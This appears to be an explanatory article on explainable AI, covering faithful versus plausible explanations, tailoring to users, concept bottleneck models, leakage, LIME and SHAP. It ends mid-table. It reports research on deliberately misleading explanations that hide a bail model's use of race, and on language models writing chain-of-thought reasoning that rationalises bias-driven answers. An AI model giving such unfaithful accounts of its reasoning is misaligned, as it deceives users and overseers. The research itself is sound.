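# Faithful explanations of deep networks, fitted to what the user believes

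## What faithful means, and what it means to fit an explanation to a user's beliefs

Explainable artificial intelligence is the branch of computer science that tries to help people understand why a machine-learning model behaves as it does. Much of its work concerns deep neural networks, the programs behind chatbots, medical image readers and some credit-scoring systems. In this field, an explanation is any statement, set of examples, highlighting or diagram that someone offers a person to help them understand the model's behavior. An explanation can misdescribe what the network does, or it can be true but fail to correct the person's wrong expectations.

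A deep network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by a set of weights, adds up the results, applies a fixed non-linear function and passes one number on to the next layer. A training procedure sets the weights automatically, starting from random values and adjusting them until the network's outputs fit the training examples. A large network has billions of weights. An engineer can print every one of them and still not know why the network refused a particular loan, because no single weight means "low income". One unit may respond to several unrelated things, and one idea may be spread over thousands of units. *Transformer Circuits Thread*, the research page of Anthropic's interpretability team, says of large language models that "nobody really knows how they work internally".

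Researchers disagree about how tangled neural networks are. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (October 2026) reported that Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, who had helped to establish the view that networks are black boxes, now thinks most neurons are readable. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind disagrees. Even if Cammarata is right, a readable neuron is only one part of a computation, and someone still has to work out which parts produced a given answer.

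Researchers try to explain models accurately in one of two ways. They can design an inherently interpretable model, whose explanation is part of how it computes its prediction. Or they can train whichever network performs best and produce a post-hoc explanation afterwards. A common post-hoc explanation is feature attribution, which scores how much each part of the input contributed to the output. Methods such as LIME and SHAP compute these scores.

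Some researchers argue that building the explanation into the model is the safer choice. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) warn in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that "inherently interpretable" is a claim that someone has to verify. Their example is attention, a mechanism in language networks that weights some words more heavily than others. Researchers had treated attention weights as a built-in explanation until several teams found reasons to doubt that the weights showed what drove the output.

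### Faithful and plausible

Jacovi and Goldberg mainly object that the field conflates faithfulness with plausibility. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what produced the model's output. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation seems to a person, whether or not it is faithful. A system trained to imitate human-written explanations will tend towards plausibility, but nothing in its training guarantees faithfulness. They worry most about a judge who reads a forecast of reoffending together with a persuasive but false account of how the model reached it.

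Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, had already built something close to that. They asked 47 law students which facts a model should use when it advises on bail. The students most clearly rejected race and gender and approved of earlier jailings and missed court dates. The researchers then built a model that relied on race and gender and ignored the other two. Because the model was a set of if-then rules and not a deep network, they could show some participants how it really worked. For others, they generated an explanation by fitting a separate set of rules to imitate the model's outputs, excluding race and gender and including the two approved facts.

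The explanation agreed with the model on 98.2% of test cases. Of the students who saw the real rules, 9.1% said they would trust the model enough to deploy it, compared with 88% of those who saw the explanation. This stage had 41 students spread over four versions, so each percentage rests on about ten people, but the gap is too large to depend on the exact figures. The trick works because rules that never mention race can reproduce much of its effect using facts correlated with it. In the limiting case that Lakkaraju and Bastani use for a proof, two features always have equal values, so the model and the explanation agree on every input even though the model uses one feature and the explanation names the other.

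*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes language models that often write reasoning to support an answer that an unstated bias seems to have already determined.

Reading an explanation more carefully won't reveal whether it is faithful. As Jacovi and Goldberg point out, people who understood the model well enough to judge that would not need the explanation. They conclude that human opinion of an explanation measures only its plausibility and should not be used to test faithfulness. They also want researchers to ask whether a method is faithful enough for a given task or region of inputs, rather than simply whether it is faithful. An explanation is an approximation, so it loses information and will disagree with the model on some inputs. This affects how explanations are fitted to people, because any account short enough to read leaves out most of the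 computation, whoever it is for, and somebody has to choose what to include.

### Predicting the model, or deciding better

Since the true causes of a network's behaviour are usually unknown, many researchers test explanations by what people can do with them. Simulatability is how well someone who has an explanation can predict the model's outputs. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) describes the two usual forms of the test. In forward simulation, a person predicts the output from an input and an explanation. In counterfactual simulation, the person sees the original input, output and explanation, then predicts what the model will do when the input changes. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) introduced a version of the counterfactual test in which researchers edit the inputs and people predict the model's behaviour on them. A person's fidelity is the share of their predictions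 that match the model's outputs. Engineers also use "fidelity" for how often an imitation model agrees with the original.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Would this change your answer?*. Given a script containing the function randomNum(max, min), the language model Gemma-3-27B wrote that randomNum(10, 2) returns values from 2 to 9, when it actually returns 2 to 11. One explanation is that the parameter names caused the error, which predicts that changing them should remove it. The error appeared in 26 of 30 responses when the parameters were named "max" and "min", and in 1 of 30 when they were named "a" and "b".

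The counterfactual form is the harder test, and it would have shown that the bail explanation was false. A student who followed the explanation's rules could predict nearly all of the model's outputs on ordinary cases. But if asked what happens when only a defendant's race is changed, the student would always answer that the output stays the same.

True information about a network's insides does not necessarily help with such predictions. Karvonen and colleagues gave a second AI model three tools for reading a network's internal activity and asked it to judge whether particular edits would change the network's behaviour. It did no better with any of the tools than with the transcript alone. One tool describes internal activity in words. When an edit did change the behaviour, these descriptions almost always covered both the edited feature and the behaviour, but they stated a causal link between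 the two in only 0.6% of cases. The same kinds of tools have helped investigators find odd behaviours deliberately trained into a model, so the result is limited to ordinary behaviour.

Human studies are expensive, so some researchers now use language models in place of people. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, found a problem with this. They asked language models to predict the labels that a text classifier would assign. The classifier was wrong on half the test set, so a model that always gave the correct label would score 0.5. Models that were given only the task and the label names, without examples or an explanation, scored above 0.7 on several datasets. Apparently they solved the task themselves and shared many of the classifier's mistakes. On one set of biographies, an explanation that linked "dentist" to teeth and dental degrees earned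 the same average score, 0.712, as one about professors and scholarship. A simulatability score therefore means little until one subtracts the score that the same predictor gets without an explanation.

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, a paper that appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, think that prediction of the model is itself only a stand-in for what people want. A doctor reads an explanation in order to treat a patient. So they value an explanation by the improvement in decisions it makes possible. Their framework starts from a decision problem: some actions, an unknown state of the world, and a payoff for each pairing of the two. Write R(X) for the average payoff of an ideal agent who sees all the features of a case, knows the true probabilities and acts on them correctly. R(∅) is the same agent's payoff from base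 rates alone, and R(H) its payoff when it sees only the decisions that people made without the explanation. The framework then has three estimands, or quantities for a study to estimate:

- The theoretic value, R(X) − R(∅), is the most that anyone could gain from the information in the case.
- The human-complementary value, R(X) − R(H), is the part of the attainable payoff that people's own decisions do not already capture.
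- The behavioural value is the average payoff of real people with the explanation minus their payoff without it, ideally from a randomised experiment.

The theoretic value is defined without reference to any explanation because an ideal agent provably gains nothing from one. An explanation depends only on the features and the model's prediction, so an ideal agent who has those could work it out alone. Explanations help people because people do not extract everything from the case in front of them. Measuring the theoretic value first shows a researcher whether the decision leaves any room for help. In the paper's medical example, a biopsy that finds disease scores 1, a needless biopsy scores 0, and no biopsy scores 0.5. On hospital records the theoretic value was about 0.12, roughly a quarter of the baseline, which is enough to make an explanation worth trying.

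Guo and colleagues also re-analysed two human experiments. In the first, participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, and highlighting from a feature-attribution method raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points. In the second, participants judged whether product reviews were positive, and the effect of explanations on accuracy ranged from a 2-point loss to a 1-point gain. The human-complementary estimates explain the difference. People are poor at spotting fake reviews but good at telling praise from complaint, and most of the explanations in the second experiment added almost no information to the participants' own judgements.

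In the hotel study, though, highlighting words at random raised accuracy by 7 points, with a confidence interval that overlaps the one for real highlighting. Jacovi and Goldberg had imagined a similar case, in which a system highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would do better with this system, even though every highlight would be false. Guo and colleagues accept the point and hold that faithfulness is neither necessary nor sufficient for an explanation to improve human understanding. That is a fair view of decision support, but anyone who wants to know why a loan was refused needs a separate check that the explanation is true, even if it improves decisions.

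### Choosing among true statements

The human-complementary value already represents the user in a limited way, through the decisions that people make unaided. A user model is a fuller representation of what a user knows, believes or will infer, held by the explaining system. Tailoring means using a user model to choose or shape an explanation. The system first finds true statements about the model being explained, then chooses among them based on what the user believes.

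In *Why do explanations fail?*, Bove, Laugel and colleagues (2024) argue for the same order. They separate failures of the system from failures in the user's interpretation, and they want developers to check faithfulness first, partly because developers can do it without users. Asking whether an explanation clashes with what an expert knows or triggers a bias in a lay reader makes sense only after that check.

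The choice can change an explanation slightly or drastically. *Learning from How Users Interpret* (2026) changes only the order of the sentences, not their content or wording. *Finding Uncommon Ground* (2025) selects content. It argues that repeating what the user already believes shows only that the system shares the belief, while including something the user did not know or did not accept shows where they disagree. A system needs a record of the user's beliefs to distinguish the two kinds of content, and *Contextualized Dynamic Explanations* (2026) proposes revising that record throughout the exchange.

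The record can include a user's beliefs about the world, her beliefs about the model, and her ways of reasoning from an explanation to a conclusion. Suppose a bank's model has refused an applicant. She may believe that her income counts as good, which is a belief about the world, and that the model ignores where people live, which is a belief about the model. *Behavior-Driven Explainability* (2026) separates these two kinds of belief formally, with one symbol for the listener's model of the system and another for the listener's background knowledge of the situation. When she reasons from the refusal letter, she may take the one factor it gives to be the only factor, or assume that the model will judge a case as she would. This last habit is called belief projection, and Bayesian Teaching, a method that chooses examples by simulating the learner, uses it.

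Each kind of error needs a different correction. A figure for her income corrects a mistaken belief about the world but doesn't help someone who misunderstands the model's rule. Ways of reasoning are the hardest to write down. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) notes that people may reason differently from the same explanation when they predict a model's behavior, and tells its annotators to ask only whether the explanation logically entails an answer. This makes the measurements cleaner but leaves out much of how people read explanations.

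A true explanation can mislead because of what people read into it. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2021) discusses models made of two parts, a selector that picks out some words of a text and a predictor that sees only those words. The selected words are highlighted as the explanation, and by construction they are all that the predictor read. For example, a film review might call a movie about the history of Iran interesting and add that the writer was disappointed it was so short. A selector that has learned to associate "Iran" with negative reviews decides that this one is negative, then passes the word "disappointed" to the predictor, because it is a plausible reason for the same verdict. The highlight accurately shows what the predictor used, but it gives the reader a false idea of why the review was classified as negative.

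The review is invented, but real models show the same weakness. When the researchers tried to guess a model's decisions from only the positions of its highlights, not the words, they did better than chance. For one model that sorted news stories into four topics, they reached 35%, where chance is 25%. To address this, they propose counting an explanation as fully satisfactory only when what caused the output matches what people will take the explanation to mean. A system that tailors explanations can still mislead its user even if it selects only from true statements, and it needs some idea of how the user reasons in order to notice.

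### What an explanation adds for one user

Jung and Nardelli (2020), in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Personalized Explainable Machine Learning*, put a number on the choosing step. Call the model's prediction ŷ, the explanation e and the user's knowledge u. In their set-up u is a summary of the case at hand: a feature the user notices, say, or the prediction of some simpler model that the user has in mind. They score an explanation by the conditional mutual information

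I(ŷ; e | u) = H(ŷ | u) − H(ŷ | u, e),

where H is uncertainty measured in bits, one bit being the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The score is the average drop in uncertainty about the prediction when someone who knows u also learns e. The best explanation is whichever one, from a permitted set, makes the drop largest.

Suppose a model refuses a loan if income is low (A) or the postcode is flagged (B), and each holds independently with probability one half. The model refuses in three of the four equally likely combinations, so a user who knows neither fact faces

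H(ŷ) = −0.75 log₂ 0.75 − 0.25 log₂ 0.25 = 0.811 bits.

Now the user learns whether A holds. Half the time income is low, so refusal is certain and no uncertainty remains. The other half of the time income is fine, so the decision depends only on the postcode and one bit of uncertainty remains. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.5 bits, so learning A removes 0.811 − 0.5 = 0.311 bits. For a user who knew A from the start, the same explanation removes no uncertainty, while learning B removes the 0.5 bits this user had left.

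| What the user knows already | Worth of learning A | Worth of learning B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.311 bits | 0.311 bits |
| Whether A holds | 0 | 0.5 bits |
| Whether B holds | 0.5 bits | 0 |

Both facts are equally true and equally important in the model, but the table ranks them differently for different people, which is a reason to tailor explanations. The postcode, for example, is worth more to someone who knows about the income than to someone who knows nothing.

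Jung and Nardelli also show how to compute the best choice of features when the prediction ŷ and the user summary u are both weighted sums of normally distributed features. The best choice is the few features that, together with u, best predict ŷ in a regression. They try the method on an aerial photograph of Helsinki, predicting one pixel's shade from its neighbours. They use a formula, the neighbours' average shade, in place of a real user, so the trial does not show whether the chosen features would help a person.

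The measure does not test whether an explanation is faithful. If the local bus route always coincided with a flagged postcode, naming the route would also score 0.5 bits, even though the model never reads it. The candidates therefore have to be true accounts of the model before the scoring starts. The score is also an average over what the user might know. An applicant who knows that her income is low gains nothing from hearing about the postcode, since her refusal was already certain, while one who knows that his income is fine gains one bit. Yet the first applicant may badly need to hear about the postcode, because if it is flagged, a better salary will not get her the loan.

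The calculation also assumes that users know the model's rule, and tracks only what they know about the case. An applicant who knows her income but firmly believes that the bank ignores postcodes has the same u, and gets the same score, as one who knows her income and understands the rule perfectly, although only the first has a false belief to correct.

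## Concept bottleneck models: networks built to explain their own predictions

One way to seek a faithful explanation is to build it into the network. A concept bottleneck model first predicts a list of concepts, which are properties a person can name, such as wing colour or the presence of a bone spur. It then computes its output from those concepts alone. The name and the standard design come from Koh, Nguyen and colleagues' *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020).

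### From image to concepts to output

Write x for an image, c for the true values of its concepts and y for the correct output. One network, g, turns the image into concept scores, g(x). A second network, f, turns those scores into a prediction, f(g(x)). Training requires examples that come with both the concepts and the output. Let L_C be the penalty for wrong concepts and L_Y the penalty for a wrong output. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training:

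- Independent training fits g to minimise L_C(g(x), c) and separately fits f to minimise L_Y(f(c), y), so f learns only from true concept values.
- Sequential training fits g in the same way, then fits f to g's predictions by minimising L_Y(f(g(x)), y).
- Joint training fits both together by minimising L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λL_C(g(x), c), where the number λ sets how much the concepts count. As λ approaches zero, the result is an ordinary network.

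The first task was to grade knee arthritis from 0 to 3, using 36,369 X-rays and ten features that radiologists look for, such as narrowing of the joint space. The second was to identify which of 200 bird species appeared in each of 11,788 photographs, using 112 yes-or-no attributes.

| Model | Typical error in knee grade | Birds misnamed |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
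| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |

The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on the X-rays, and a sequential bottleneck model trained on a quarter of the data did about as well as an ordinary network trained on all of it. On the birds, the bottleneck lowered accuracy by 2.4 percentage points with joint training and by over six with the other methods. When Koh and colleagues tried to read the bird attributes out of an ordinary network after training, they got about 9% of them wrong, compared with 3% for the bottleneck models.

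The design also lets a person correct the model. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is a flaw in the image, she can change that score and run f again. Koh and colleagues simulated this by replacing predicted concepts with the recorded true values. Correcting two concepts per X-ray reduced the typical error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. Corrections helped most after independent training, because f had learned from true values. In a joint model with a very small λ, however, they made the grades slightly less accurate, because the numbers in that model's concept slots no longer matched the concepts.

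### Rudin's argument and the replies

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that people making high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models instead of post-hoc explanations of black boxes. If an explanation matched a black box on every input, it would be equivalent to the model, and nobody would need the original. Any other explanation is wrong on some inputs, and its user can't tell which ones.

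A simple model can closely match another model's predictions and still mislead people about how that model works. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to the scores of COMPAS, a commercial program that predicts reoffending for American courts. Their model used race, and they accused COMPAS of using it too. Rudin thinks COMPAS may depend on race only through age and criminal history, which correlate with it. If so, the journalists made the opposite error to the one in Lakkaraju and Bastani's bail experiment, where the explanation hid the use of race.

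Rudin's alternative to COMPAS predicts rearrest equally well with three rules about age and past crimes. It also leaves less room for data-entry errors. COMPAS takes more than 130 inputs, so if clerks mistype 1% of them, about 73% of forms will contain an error.

Rudin calls it a myth that interpretable models are less accurate, and she has good evidence for tables of meaningful facts. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's power grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%. The claim is harder to support for images. She expects that designers can build some interpretability into image models without losing accuracy, which fits the knee results but not the bird results.

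Interpretable models also face economic obstacles. A company can charge for each COMPAS score, but it could hardly charge for applying three published rules, and Rudin sees policy as the only way around this. Concept bottleneck models also need concept labels, which take a radiologist's time to produce for X-rays. Koh and colleagues answer that a doctor already reading an image can add labels with little extra effort, and that good concepts may reduce the number of images needed.

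A concept bottleneck model only partly meets Rudin's request, though. Anyone can follow three rules from start to finish. In a bottleneck model, a person may be able to follow the step from concepts to output, but g, which predicts the concepts from the input, is still a deep network.

### Concept leakage

The model passes each concept to f as a numerical score. A score of 0.3 for "bone spur" may also depend on other things in the X-ray, and f can learn to use that extra information. This is called concept leakage, and when it happens, the stated concepts are only part of the reason for the prediction.

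Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this with handwritten digits in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. They removed all the 4s and 5s, then built a model to tell odd digits from even ones using two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". Both concepts were false for every image, so the model should have scored 50%, but it scored 69%.

The concept score for 4 carries the extra information because it reflects how far an image lies from the boundary between 4s and everything else. A 9 may look more like a 4 than a 0 does, and so get a higher score. Two such scores roughly locate each image within the data, and f learns which regions contain mostly odd digits. The researchers had finished training g before they introduced the odd-or-even task, so leakage does not require joint training.

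*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures leakage as

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c),

where ĉ stands for the predicted scores. As in Jung and Nardelli's measure, the result is in bits: it is how much the scores reveal about the output to someone who already knows the true concepts. In the digit experiment the true concepts reveal nothing, so H(y | c) is one bit. Guessing correctly 69% of the time takes at least 0.11 bits, all of which must have leaked.

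Leakage gets worse when the list of concepts is incomplete. In another of Mahinpei and colleagues' tests, the output was "yes" if at least two of three independent numbers were positive, but the model had concepts for only two of them. The model was scored on how often it ranked a random "yes" case above a random "no" case. Someone who knows only the two true concepts can rank a pair correctly unless exactly one of the two numbers is positive in both cases, where they have to guess. This happens in a quarter of pairs, so their best possible score is 1 − 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.875. The jointly trained model scored 0.999, so its two concept scores must have carried information about the third number.

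Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, found the same problem in the knee X-rays. They trained models that each used a single concept to predict the grade. For one of the ten concepts, a model given the concept's true value had a typical error of 0.80, while a joint model that had to predict the concept from the X-ray had an error of 0.44. Using all ten concepts reduced the joint model's error only to 0.42. The single predicted value therefore carried nearly all the network's information about the grade, including information beyond the concept it was named for.

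Margeloiu and colleagues also drew saliency maps, which colour each pixel by how much it affects a score. The maps for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird. The researchers acknowledge that the maps may be unreliable. But if the maps are accurate, someone who sees "striped wing" as the reason for a prediction would be wrong to expect repainting the wing alone to change that prediction.

### Attempts at repair

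Leakage is hard to detect because it does not directly harm accuracy, as *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) points out. A low leakage score does not guarantee that a model uses its concepts, either. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) scored four designs on leakage, measured as the extra information their concepts carried about the output. The original design scored 0.052 and the worst 0.108. Another scored only 0.002 because it bypassed its concepts and predicted the output from the image.

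Rounding every score to yes or no, the obvious repair, discards the model's uncertainty and may not stop the leak. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts, defined by random cuts through the data, could locate an image surprisingly well. They also tried adding an unlabelled slot for whatever the named concepts missed, but it did not reliably pick up the missing concept. Removing the correlations between concepts left other kinds of dependence in place.

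Independent training seems the most likely of the three methods to work as its designers intended, because f is trained only on true concept values and so can't learn to use anything else in the scores. Margeloiu and colleagues think it may be the only one that works as intended. On the bird data, though, it was less accurate than joint training.

*Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, Tong and colleagues, 2026) presents a method from MIT and the Polytechnic University of Milan that addresses the shortage of concept labels and limits how many concepts each prediction can use. The researchers start with an ordinary trained image network and fit a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rebuilds the first one's internal activity from a few active units at a time, so that each unit tends to respond to one thing. GPT-4.1, a language model that can read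 images, names each unit after seeing ten images that activate it and ten that don't, then marks the concept as present or absent in about 1,000 images. The researchers then train a new bottleneck on these labels, with a weighted sum as its last step. Naming and labelling cost about 16 cents per concept, or roughly $420 for the 2,648 concepts used on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs.

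Training penalises the weights until, on average, five concepts account for at least 95% of the total contribution to a class's score. With that limit, the model named 73.7% of birds correctly, compared with 69.1% for the best earlier bottleneck and 76.7% for the original network. On ImageNet, the corresponding figures were 72.2%, 62.2% and 76.2%. De Santis told MIT News, "Black-box models that are not interpretable still outperform ours" (*Improving AI models' ability to explain their predictions*, March 2026).

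To test for leakage, De Santis and colleagues replaced the concept names with random words and retrained the models. With three to five concepts per prediction, the real names did better, though even at five the random-word models scored far above chance. With ten or more, random words did about as well as the real names, so high accuracy was no evidence that the names meant anything. The explanations also describe only the new model. Its bottleneck uses the original network's internal activity but makes its own decision, which sometimes differs from the original network's.

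### Explanations that come before the prediction

Some networks produce an explanation alongside the prediction, so the explanation plays no part in it. Others compute the explanation first but then process it so much that its effect is hard to trace. Lobet and Chiaromonte (2026), in *Aligned explanations in neural networks*, rule out both with a condition called immediate precedence. The network must compute the explanation before the prediction, then combine it into the prediction by a simple operation, preferably a single weighted sum:

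y = a + Σ π_d z_d,

where a is a constant, each z_d is a feature and each weight π_d says how much that feature counts. They also require every feature to have an unambiguous meaning.

| Design | Simple final step | Unambiguous features |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model with a few plain inputs | Yes | Yes |
| Ordinary network, read at its last layer | Yes | No |
| Concept bottleneck with a weighted sum | Yes | Only if the concept labels are |
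| Self-explaining network with learned concepts | Yes | Only if the concept labels are |
| B-cos network | No | Yes |
| PiNet | Yes | Yes, if the designer chooses plain features |

Koh and colleagues' bird model passes the first test because its f is a weighted sum, but their knee model fails because its f is a three-layer network. When they replaced that network with a weighted sum, accuracy stayed about the same but corrections helped less, and they could not explain why. The B-cos network, an image classifier, can be rewritten as a weighted sum of pixels, but only by collapsing many layers of computation into the weights.

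Lobet and Chiaromonte's own design, the PiNet, uses a deep network to produce a weight for each pixel of an image, then multiplies each pixel by its weight and adds up the results. They tested it on deciding whether a drawing of simple shapes contained a triangle. With a poorly chosen architecture, the model predicted accurately but its weights looked random, even though those weights produced the prediction. Better architectures and some extra training made the weights about as good as the maps from Grad-CAM, a standard post-hoc method. Showing the network 25 drawings with the triangles marked made the weights nearly perfect.

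An explanation can come immediately before the prediction and still not show where its weights come from. Lobet and Chiaromonte give the example of a model that highlights a cat because it has detected a litter box. The highlighted pixels add up to the answer "cat", but someone looking at them would not guess that the box mattered. Jacovi and Goldberg's film-review model had the same flaw.

### Concept bottlenecks in language models

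A general language model needs concepts for almost anything people write about, so labels are a bigger problem than they are for a bird classifier. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024) describes an earlier text classifier that had to query GPT-4 several times for each text, which limited it to samples of 250 texts.

The company Guide Labs has since trained a language model with a concept bottleneck from the start. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, the company's technical report, describe the model, Steerling-8B. It has about eight billion parameters and learned by filling in masked words. Just before it scores the possible words, a concept module divides its internal state into parts. The score of each candidate word y is then

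ℓ_y = Σ_c φ_c(y) + ρ(y),

where φ_c(y) is the contribution of concept c and ρ(y) is whatever no concept accounts for. Because this is a sum, removing a concept's contribution changes the score by exactly that amount. The masking helps too. Steerling-8B has learned to handle missing words, so masking a word in the prompt is a fair test of how much it mattered, whereas post-hoc methods such as SHAP often substitute something the model has never met.

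Madsen and colleagues call a model inherently interpretable only if it meets five conditions. The concepts must be part of the computation, their contributions must predict the effect of changing them, and those changes must resemble what the model was trained on. The human description of each concept must also be accurate, and the concepts must account for enough of the prediction. Leakage makes the description inaccurate. If a "sports" variable also carries information about gender, its label is incomplete, even though its contribution may be numerically exact.

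In the online forum discussion *Steerling-8B*, a critic objected that training a model to match concept labels could make it look interpretable even if the concepts had no effect on its decisions. The sum answers part of this objection, since every contribution enters the score, but it can't show that the labels are accurate. Many of the concepts also have no label from training. According to Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B*, the model has about 33,000 labelled concepts and about 100,000 that it discovered itself, which the company interprets afterwards from the words they favour.

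Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. In smaller training runs, the penalty for adding the concept module stayed roughly constant as computing power grew. This suggests that larger models could use the module too, though the company has not built one. In June 2026, the company opened Steerling-8B to invited users through a platform called Clarity, which *Introducing Clarity* (Plant and Guo, 2026) describes as a research preview.

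### Whose concepts

For the knees, Koh and colleagues used radiologists' concepts, which suit the task because radiologists assign the grade from those same features. For the birds, they set each concept label by majority vote within a species. If more than half of the crows in the data had black wings, every crow was labeled black-winged. A user who sees a brown-winged crow and corrects the wing-color score may therefore push the model away from the right answer.

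De Santis and colleagues' method takes concepts from the network and uses GPT-4.1 to name them. Some of the names are doubtful. For a common kind of mole, the model used terms related to skin tone, probably because GPT-4.1 overinterpreted highlighted skin around the mole. A network may also have useful concepts that its users lack, as researchers found with the chess program AlphaZero.

Guide Labs also used a language model to tag 44 million passages of text. The company grouped the tags, and a language model named the groups. To check the names, the company showed nine people the words most strongly associated with each of 100 concepts. They recognised a clear concept in 55% of their responses and found the words incoherent or noisy in 17%. In a second round, on 34 concepts, raters who did not know where the names came from scored the model's names 3.98 out of 5 for fit and names written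 by other people 3.50. So in this small sample, the model's names were at least as good as human ones. But the standard is that someone with suitable expertise can understand a concept, and 38% of the library is science, so judging many of the concepts may require scientific training.

A user who doesn't know a term learns nothing from a true explanation that relies on it. It may be worse if she knows the term but uses it differently. Suppose a doctor has a lower threshold for calling a joint space narrow than the radiologists who labelled the training data. She will expect severe grades where the model gives mild ones, and if she changes the model's concept value to match her own judgement, the resulting grade will be too high by the standard the model learned. She couldn't detect the mismatch from the explanation, because it uses the same word she does.

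A third user may care about something that isn't on the list of concepts. Koh and colleagues consider letting the output also depend directly on the image, but then changing one concept no longer shows its full effect, because the output may also get the same information from the image. They also suggest asking people for concepts in areas where no profession has an agreed set. Crowdworkers have already supplied concepts for telling honest reviews from deceptive ones, though everyone who uses the finished model still gets the same list.

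## LIME and SHAP: feature weights extracted from a trained network

Most networks in use have no concept bottleneck, so explaining them requires a post-hoc method such as LIME or SHAP. Both methods feed the model altered inputs, record how its outputs change, and use the results to calculate a weight for each feature. They don't need access to the model's internals, so the same code works on a deep network, a forest of decision trees or a credit-scoring formula.

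### How LIME works

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which stands for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. A complicated model may behave simply near any one input. LIME therefore fits a surrogate model, a simple imitation that people read in place of the original, to that neighbourhood alone. For a text classifier it works like this:

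1. List the words in the text, each of which can be present or absent. For an image, the pieces are patches of similar pixels.
2. Make several thousand copies, deleting a random selection of words from each, or greying out patches.
3. Run the model on every copy and record its output.
4. Weight each copy by its closeness to the original, so that a copy missing two words counts for more than one missing twenty.
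5. Fit a weighted sum of at most K words to the recorded outputs. The weights in this sum are the explanation.

Formally, LIME looks for the surrogate g that minimises

L(f, g, π_x) + Ω(g), where L = Σ π_x(z) (f(z) − g(z′))².

Here f is the model, z is an altered copy of the original input x, and z′ is the list of pieces present in z. The closeness weight π_x(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²) shrinks as the distance D between x and z grows. Ω penalizes complexity and is infinite for any surrogate with more than K words. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that K could depend on how many words a user can handle, though they kept it constant.

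"Why Should I Trust You?" tests whether LIME finds the features that matter, using simple classifiers trained to rely on at most ten words for any one text. LIME recovered over 90% of those words. This is good evidence that LIME works on logistic regressions and small decision trees, but nobody has a comparable list of the features a deep network uses.

They also tested whether LIME exposes a bad model. They trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. The classifier learned to detect snow. They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. Two of the predictions were wrong: a husky in snow and a wolf without it. Before seeing LIME's highlighted patches, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. Afterward, 3 trusted it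 and 25 mentioned snow. No comparison group looked at the photographs a second time without the patches, but the change is large.

LIME can explain a prediction only in terms of the pieces it divides the input into. If a model labels sepia photographs as "retro", no patch accounts for the label, because the tint covers the whole image. A weighted sum will also fit badly if the model's output bends sharply even close to the input, although LIME can report how bad the fit is. Because the copies are random, explanations can also vary by chance. Ribeiro and colleagues thought the closeness weights made LIME fairly robust to this, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) counts the sampling among the sources of uncertainty that users should not overlook.

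### How SHAP works

LIME uses closeness weights chosen by judgement. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which derives its weights from the Shapley value, a rule in game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. In SHAP, the players are the features, and the winnings are the difference between the model's output for the input being explained and its average output.

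Let v(S) be the model's average output when only the features in the set S are known. With M features in total, the weight of feature i is

φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. In words, reveal the features one at a time, note how much the average output moves when i appears, and average that movement over all possible orders.

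Lundberg and Lee proved that these are the only additive weights with three properties:

- Local accuracy: the weights and the average output add up to the model's output for this input.
- Missingness: a feature that is absent gets a weight of zero.
- Consistency: if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other features are, its weight does not fall.

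The loan model from the first section, which refuses anyone with a low income or a flagged postcode, is small enough to work through by hand. If a refusal counts as 1 and an acceptance as 0, the model's average output is 0.75.

Take an applicant with a low income and an unflagged postcode. Learning about the income first raises the average from 0.75 to 1, a change of +0.25. If the postcode comes first, the average falls to 0.5, and learning about the income then raises it to 1, a change of +0.5. There are only two orders, so

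φ_income = ½(0.25) + ½(0.5) = 0.375,

φ_postcode = ½(0.5 − 0.75) + ½(1 − 1) = −0.125.

The two weights add up to 0.25, which is the difference between the output, 1, and the average, 0.75. The same steps give the other rows.

| Applicant | Output | Weight of income | Weight of postcode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low income, flagged postcode | 1 | +0.125 | +0.125 |
| Low income, unflagged postcode | 1 | +0.375 | −0.125 |
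| Good income, flagged postcode | 1 | −0.125 | +0.375 |
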